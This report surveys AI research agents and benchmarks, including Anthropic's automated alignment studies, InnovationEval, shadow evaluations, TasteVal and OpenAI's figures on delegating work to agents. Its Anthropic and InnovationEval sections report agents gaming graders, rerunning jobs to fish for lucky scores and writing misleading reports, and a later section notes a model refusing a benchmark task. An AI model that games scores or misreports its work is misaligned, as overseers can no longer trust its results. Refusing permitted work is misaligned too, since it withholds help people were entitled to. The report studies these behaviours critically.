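In each round, the system picks several nodes and extends them in parallel. It marks a node as buggy if the code crashed or if a model that can read images found something wrong with the plots. The next attempt from a buggy node tries to repair it. A language model chooses the most promising working node to refine. The system also repeats experiments with different random seeds, which makes a lucky result easier to spot. At the end of each stage, a model selects the best node as the starting point for the next.

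The tree lets the system back out of a dead end, but it protects less against a hidden mistake in the selected node, because all later experiments build on that node.

An automated reviewer then grades the paper by generating five separate reviews and combining them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues tested it on past submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and measured its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017–2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen in training. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, where two committees judged the same papers.

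The automated reviewer and the human committees have equal averages but opposite weaknesses. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, while the human committees had a false acceptance rate of 17%. The automated reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard against bad papers. The human committees were much more likely to reject papers that the other committee had accepted.

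In the best-known test of the system, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers it had generated to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper.

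It was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at such a workshop, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would get in about 22% of the time, so one success in three doesn't show that the system's papers were better or worse than typical submissions. People had chosen the three papers from a pool of 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts, though they edited nothing.

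The successful paper contained an error that passed unnoticed from step to step. The paper tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a small network handle arithmetic expressions it hadn't seen before, and concluded that the penalty didn't help. But the system had generated the training and test sets at random without checking for duplicates, and about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. The experiment ran normally, and the reviewers recommended the paper. The team found the overlap by examining the code.

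Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, and they advise treating the system's papers as hints to follow up. Newer models and more compute both raised the scores the automated reviewer gave to papers. The workshop result dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what late-2026 models could do in the same system.

### Memory, parallel agents and shared notes

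A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a project that lasts days produces far more. Harnesses therefore save notes in files, which the agent reads when it starts a new session.

The simplest way for an agent to keep track of its earlier work is a logbook. In the case study *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent wrote one entry per hypothesis and reread the whole log at the start of each session. On long projects the log grew too long for the agent to use effectively, so it also wrote a short summary of "empirical laws", which it updated from time to time.

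Other systems divide their notes by purpose. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes separate memories for findings and code, because the agent that directs the research needs the results of earlier experiments, and the agent that writes the code needs the existing code. The agent in *Epi* (2026) also records dead ends and why it abandoned them. But an agent may not act on what's in the notes, as Amazon's repeated 100-epoch runs showed.

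Notes can also preserve mistakes. If an agent records a lucky result as a general rule, every later session starts from a false premise. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that a summary may also drop a safety rule because it seems irrelevant until the agent breaks it.

Running several agents in parallel lets a project test more ideas, but the agents need to share what they learn. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings: a database that agents could search by keyword, a more capable search service, and copying all the findings into each agent's workspace. Copying worked best because agents could come across results they wouldn't have known to search for. Sharing doesn't stop agents from all choosing similar ideas, which was a problem in Anthropic's first large test.

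### Anthropic's first study: learning from a weaker supervisor

Anthropic has run two studies in which agents chose their own research methods and an automatic test graded the results. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) summarises the first study, and Wen and colleagues give the full account. The research problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for a problem people may face later, that of supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer.

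The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained by weak teacher} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If it reaches 75% with the weak teacher's help, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

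Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. This work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. The methods' performance on other tasks is therefore better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic made only one attempt, using a simple scoring method, so the idea might still work at that scale with more effort.

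The agents did best with a little guidance. Each started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. A fixed workflow also worsened their results, because agents following it ran full experiments before checking doubtful assumptions. When they could choose their own steps, they ran a small test first.

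The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which gave them the right answers without the weak teacher. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden answers. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

### Anthropic's second study: ten alignment failures

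In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported on a broader test. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, giving in to harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The agents worked on one failure at a time:

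1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey.
2. Five other agents read the survey and the results so far. Each picks a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checks the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
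5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
6. The agent posts its results to a shared forum, saves its notes and starts a fresh session. The team continues for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes. It combines the results from each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

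The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and averaged two and a half years in the field. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

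The comparison favoured the agents, because they scored about 150 methods for each failure while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be too high. Chen and colleagues accept both points and see the result as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

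An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so a search by five agents over 48 hours costs about $960, plus GPU time. By comparison, Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200.

Chen and colleagues compared agents that started from one of the researchers' ideas with agents that chose their own direction, in 30 runs each, and found similar results. Agents in the first group had to try the human idea fairly but could then abandon it. Both groups had read the same survey of earlier human work. The experiment therefore suggests that one more human idea adds little on a problem with a good benchmark and a large literature, but it didn't test what agents could do without human ideas.

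When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, the team did no better. This seems to conflict with the first study, where different starting directions helped a great deal. One possible reason is that the survey already supplied enough good starting points. In a test on sycophancy, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though there was only one run with the survey and one without.

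The methods transferred better than those in the first study. They improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods the agents developed against only one didn't generalise.

Even the larger models in these transfer tests were small by frontier standards, so Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent running the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison probably overstates the agent's success, because the agent was optimising for the same automated audit that produced these figures. The audit also covered only the ten failures,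 which are a small part of what Anthropic's full alignment training has to address.

Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caution that results on well-measured failures may not carry over to open-ended research, where no benchmark shows whether an idea is bad.

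### How errors compound

Suppose a project has 20 steps, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the project, the chance of success is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If a research agent has a 95% chance of completing each step correctly, and one failed step ruins the project, a 20-step project fails almost two times out of three. With 100 steps, the chance of success falls to 0.6%. For a 20-step project to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

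Repairing errors changes the result considerably. If the agent catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors before they affect later work, the chance of success becomes

$$P = \left[1 - 0.05(1-r)\right]^{20}$$

| Share of errors repaired | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% |

Catching errors early also saves time. If the agent can check each step perfectly and redo it until it is right, the project takes about 21 steps on average (20 divided by 0.95). If it can check only the finished project and must start over after a failure, the average rises to about 56 steps (20 divided by 0.36).

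Agents are far from this ideal. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. If the agent in the 20-step example recovered from 30.5% of its failed projects, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to about 55%.

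Rahman and colleagues also found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. If the average error rate stays at 5% but an error makes another one 12 times as likely on the next step, about 51% of 20-step projects contain no errors, compared with 36% when errors are independent. The projects that do go wrong contain more errors and may be harder to rescue. *The Horizon Gap* describes a similar pattern, in which long runs tend to go either well or badly off course.

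Predicting success on long projects from success on short ones is therefore risky. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing per unit of work. In the example above, the chance of success would then halve about every 13.5 steps. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences in task difficulty alone could produce the same data, because the runs that last longest tend to be on easier tasks. Success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show which explanation is right.

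Agents often fail to use the evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on web research questions. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough to recover in only 35 runs. More often the plan was at fault, so an agent that returned to an earlier state would have followed the same plan again.

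Agents recover from mistakes more easily when the task gives them feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because tests and error messages exposed them. In research, a crash provides this kind of feedback, but the overlapping test set in The AI Scientist's paper did not.

A separate checker can supply some of the missing feedback, but general-purpose models are not very good at finding mistakes. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Scout, to find mistakes, and it did better. When Scout chose the best of several attempts by the same agent, success on computer-use tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. On biological data analysis, the closest of the three areas to scientific research, success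 rose only from 50.1% to 53.2%.

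## Tests of whether agents can do open-ended research

The agents in Anthropic's alignment studies chose their own methods, but people had picked the problems and written the programs that graded the answers. Open-ended research has no such grader. In the second half of 2026, researchers published three tests that left more of the work to agents. Agents fell far short of human researchers in InnovationEval and in a pair of "shadow evaluations", but the best model beat human experts in TasteVal.

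### What a scorer leaves out

People do a lot of research for an agent before it starts on a typical research benchmark. *ResearchGym* (2026) takes prominent conference papers, keeps each paper's datasets, grading scripts and the older methods to beat, and removes only the new method, which the agent has to replace. That can be hard, but the original researchers have already found a question worth asking and a way to tell whether someone has answered it. Prime Intellect likewise gave its speedrun agents a fixed target and a rulebook.

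An automatic scorer can miss flaws in a method such as sparse attention, in which a model skips most pairs of words. An engineer can easily write a scorer for the method's speed, but it is harder to test whether the model has lost anything important, because someone must first decide what to look for. The model might do well on short passages and still fail to recall a name from 50 pages earlier, so a bad method could pass a scorer that used only short passages. A fair test also needs a comparison with an ordinary model that the team has tuned with equal care. Even then, someone has to work out whether a slightly lower score reflects a real loss.

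Researchers often call the judgement behind such decisions "research taste". *TastyBench toward measuring research taste in LLM* divides it into strategic taste, or choosing the problem, and tactical taste, or choosing how to attack it. Tactical taste is easier to test because an experiment soon turns out well or badly, while it may take years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing.

One shortcut is to test whether models can predict which projects experts prefer. Anthropic did this in TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and found that models predicted the experts' choices less accurately than human researchers did. But those choices are not a very reliable standard. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with them 77% of the time. According to a reply to a reader of *TASTE can AI models judge AI safety research proposals*, the researchers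 agreed more often than chance only after discussing their judgements.

### InnovationEval: inventing a training method

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to find out whether agents could invent something as good as a recent human invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a language model learns from its own mistakes. SDPO is a form of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

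Epoch AI gave the task to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. It had to come up with a new technique, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. Epoch AI set the goal and the measures of success, so the test did not cover choosing a research question.

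Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the parts of Sol's method that were within the task's scope. Sol seems to have reached even this by copying earlier methods, so the result isn't evidence of invention.

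Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from the random variation between them. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they can't say how much of it was deliberate.

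The write-ups also exaggerated the agents' originality. They described at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely mentioned earlier work that the agents' reasoning showed they had used. The individual statements weren't exactly untrue, but someone who read only the write-ups would have thought that both agents had succeeded, so a person has to check all of an agent's work before relying on it.

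By the time Epoch AI finished its analysis, newer models were available that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO when describing its method, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Epoch AI also ran Fable 5 again and gave it the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the published result. The agents had trouble making a good idea work even when they had one, so a shortage of ideas can't be their only problem.

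The first round covers only one invention, which was successful. Given 3,000 GPU-hours, many capable researchers would also fail to match a particular good paper, so the 15% figure doesn't mean that an agent is 15% as good as a person.

Agents also produced misleading reports in another benchmark, Into the Unknown, in which nine agents wrote 135 papers on open questions from American national laboratories. According to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written news summary, 114 of the papers failed an integrity check, and several agents reported experiments they had never run. No paper met all of the experts' requirements.

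### Shadow evaluations: answering an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left more decisions to the agents. The study used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. Each paper's authors wrote out a central question from it without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then tried to answer the question in a paper of its own, which the original authors graded as if they were reviewing for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing its findings.

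One question was whether developers can split a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. When new data stop resembling the old, these models can become less accurate without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect a drop in accuracy without access to the correct answers.

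Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to spend on model use, additional credit for GPUs and full access to the web. They initially had five days, but Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth after the agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated "Weak Reject".

The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 (a reject) and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 (a strong reject). The agents could do the engineering, so that wasn't the reason for the low scores. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU machines and compiled complete papers, and needed help with only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors were also impressed by the agents' reading of earlier work, and said the agents' first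 hypotheses were much like their own initial ones.

The agents went wrong once those hypotheses ran into trouble. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what a good paper needs | The agents tested ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and presented the weak negative results as findings |
| Uncreative responses to problems | When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and made narrower claims instead of redesigning the experiments |
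| Failure to start again | The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a new one, with more than 100 hours left |
| Poor sense of time and money | The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent |
| Forgetting instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review |

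The alarm agent's main conclusion shows how the failures combined. The agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they failed to predict a loss of accuracy, and concluded that no internal signal could do better than existing methods. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A few failed attempts can't rule out every other approach, especially when they were quick and mostly used artificial data.

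The agents could get feedback at any time from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. AI systems may therefore be better at spotting weak research than at fixing it. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

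Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the final papers misrepresented their results, in contrast to what InnovationEval found. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agents, which were told to double-check, caught every case. The different goals may explain part of the contrast. In InnovationEval a lucky rerun raised the score, whereas the agents in the Kirgis study had no fixed score to raise and could finish with an honest negative result.

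Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The core research team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. However, the graders' objections were specific enough that simple bias is unlikely to explain such low scores. Some of the team's collaborators attribute the failures to faulty reasoning or fixation on early ideas, not to a lack of creativity.

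The harness is a more serious concern, because a bug forced OpenClaw to restart 14 times in the alarm project and five times in the personality project, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Sol found a real dataset, a clear improvement on Opus 4.8. But it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It made no original contribution either.

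Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues didn't use it for these projects. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, Fable 5's poor result there may understate what Anthropic's own researchers could get from the model.

### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the narrower skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results when the problem is fixed. It has eight new tasks, such as selecting text to train a language model on, and splits the work between two agents. The model being tested acts as the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher can use one GPU for up to 40 hours and sees a score for each solution, but the final result is based on a hidden test set.

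Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who took the Researcher's role under the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. They then measured how much computing a model needed to do equally well:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

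If a model takes 20 hours to match an expert's final score after 40 hours, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier is almost the same, 2.25, when everyone is scored on the other seven. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

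The range is wide because results differed enormously between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier. For the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final solutions has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because extra compute usually brings smaller and smaller gains. If doubling the compute raises a score by only 15%, a model that scores 15% higher with the same compute has improved the result as much as doubling the compute would.

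A large multiplier doesn't require original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the solutions that AI Researchers had chosen to submit. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined known components, and a few changed a component substantially. None contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, which suggests that people also rely on known methods when they have one GPU and 40 hours.

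The experts were better at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much identical runs differed, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that difference. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, though TasteVal's hidden test set limits the harm from this.

TasteVal also has an unusually clean scorer, which typically runs in less than ten minutes. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher wasn't told how its work would be graded and saw no scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four tasks. It may also exaggerate the model's disadvantage, because the experts it was compared with had seen their scores.

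### How all three results can be true

The tests differ in how much people decided for the agent, and in what they compared it with.

| | TasteVal | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | A problem, data and frequent scores | A goal, measures of success and a method to beat | A research question and a deadline |
| What the agent had to decide | Which experiment to run next | What new method to try and how to make it work | What to claim, how to test it and when to start again |
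| Standard of comparison | The best of at least two experts with the same budget | One successful published method | A top conference, as judged by people who had studied the same question |
| Best result | 2.3 times the expert's compute efficiency | 15% of the human gain | 2 out of 6 |

Some of the difference arises because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed the other two tests. But Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, the model used for both shadow evaluation papers. Its multiplier was 0.84, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 1.78, so it may have been about as efficient as the best expert. It did almost as well when it wrote its own code. The same model could therefore choose experiments nearly as well as an expert when it had a clear score to improve, but still misjudge what an open question required.

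The choice of human baseline also matters. An expert with 40 GPU-hours has time to combine a few known techniques, and Opus 5.5 does that very efficiently. SDPO, a new technique that had already proved successful, is a much higher standard. If Jaffe and Sherburn had compared their models with the best paper on each problem, the multipliers would probably have been far lower.

TasteVal best suits parts of AI research with a quick and reliable measure of success, such as tuning a training recipe. It gives little information about whether the recipe was worth working on. The shadow evaluations cover more of that judgement, but they include only two projects, too few to reliably estimate how often agents would fail. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports similar results from its benchmark, which gives agents 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success for 25 machine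 learning problems. All five models tested fell below the target.

### Why mathematics is different

In autumn 2026, AI settled several major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

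The question concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

For larger matrices, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of a huge number of products. The minus signs in the determinant make shortcuts possible, so a computer can calculate it quickly even for a large matrix. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut over ordinary numbers, meaning that no method can compute it with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

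AI produced both proofs within weeks of failing to match one paper on post-training. The main difference between the tasks is how people can check the answer. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that verifies that each step follows from the ones before. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. After that, no one has to take a long and unfamiliar argument on trust, and an AI system can discard a failed attempt without waiting for an expert to read it.

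Most claims in AI research can't be proved by a program that only checks the code. To find out whether a new form of sparse attention will work well in a frontier model, for example, a company has to train models and judge whether the comparison was fair. Kirgis and colleagues found that experts can take days to review an open-ended paper. Even then, the experts may disagree about its importance.

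Mathematicians had also chosen the VP versus VNP question decades earlier and agreed on what would count as an answer, so the proofs don't show that AI can choose good questions. But they do make it hard to argue that AI systems lack creativity in general, since human experts had failed to solve the problem for more than 40 years. The agents in the shadow evaluations may have lacked a reliable sign that they should try another approach, more than the ability to think of one.

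### Whether judgement will remain a barrier

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, expect fast progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, such as making AI systems more efficient. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they doubt that this alone will lead to explosive progress. If open-ended work turns out to be essential and hard to automate, it will become the bottleneck.

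Some of the weaknesses have persisted through several generations of models. Wu et al. (2026), in *InnovatorBench*, saw impatience and poor resource management in agents built on models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5, and Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same in Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also seem to be worse at choosing questions than at designing studies. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Tests on AI research found the same split as this political science study.

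Newer models haven't closed the gap in less tidy work either. Epoch AI tests models on jobs its own staff do, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that both newer models still fell short of the standard for an employee.

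The case for rapid improvement rests mainly on TasteVal's trend. If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, it will grow 16-fold in a year. AI companies may not be training their models specifically to choose experiments well, in which case easy gains could remain. The agents' work is also becoming a little more inventive. Solutions that substantially changed a known component were rare on TasteVal before GPT-5.6 Sol. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Fable added new ideas to the best existing solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule of an older one, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*.

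These gains all come from tasks that a program can score, and the disagreement is largely about whether they carry over to work that can't be scored this way. When a program grades each attempt, companies can train a model by trial and error. To train judgement on open questions in the same way, they would need an AI reviewer that can reliably tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues think this could lead to quick progress, though their own reviewers judged only bad papers.

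TasteVal's hidden-scorer tasks provide a little direct evidence. Opus 5.0 had eight times the multiplier of Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, when scores were visible. Both did worse with scores hidden, but Opus 5.0 was still more than nine times as efficient. On those four tasks, the ability to work without a scorer improved about as fast as the ability to work with one. Both models were given well-defined problems, so the comparison doesn't measure how quickly AI is getting better at choosing problems.

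## Delegating research tasks to agents at OpenAI

OpenAI published reports on 6 September and 18 November 2026 that measured what happens when researchers give agents their everyday work instead of a prepared test. Its agents now run for several times as many hours as its researchers work, and in October they finished nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Research has probably sped up much less than agent use has grown, because people still have to write the instructions, check the results and redo failed work.

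### The research intern goal

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. In its September report, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had met the first goal, with an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person days.

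The definition doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may have. In the six months before the report, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, in which a person corrected or redirected the agent. Such help is compatible with the definition, since human interns need direction too, but it makes reaching the goal weak evidence about what agents can do alone.

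The 2028 target is harder because that system would set its own research questions. The agents in the shadow evaluations wrote poor papers even when people supplied the question, so steady progress on well-defined tasks may not be enough to reach the 2028 target.

### How much the agents work

Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figure in the November report as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase, which implies an earlier level of about half a workday. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

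Spending has also grown quickly. Willison (2026) describes a chart in the September report showing that the value of the median researcher's daily use rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June. The table continues the series at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Its September values are calculated from the growth rates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

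| Value of agent use per day | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | About $1,480 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | About $11,200 | $23,000 |

The median roughly quadrupled in two months, which agrees with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day would come to $600,000. OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models than its customers would.

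Neither hours nor dollars measure useful work. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress adds as much to the total hours as one that solves a problem in that time. OpenAI says spending can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models, or because the models and the software around them start to behave differently. The company also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

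### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI estimated success rates for the September report by using another AI agent to classify tasks that researchers had delegated. The method grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and excluded those whose outcome it could not establish. OpenAI changed the method for the November report, which gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

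Results varied much more by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. In the sparse attention project, an agent might monitor the test models well as they train overnight, but fail to write the code that lets the finished model skip pairs of words when it answers users.

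One likely reason is that inference code must be correct and fast, and must fit into a large existing system. METR's early-2025 trial also found that assistants helped little with large, mature codebases. It may be easier to score well on monitoring. If nine out of ten runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right 90% of the time but miss every failure. How much this inflates the 79% depends on what the classifier counted as a success.

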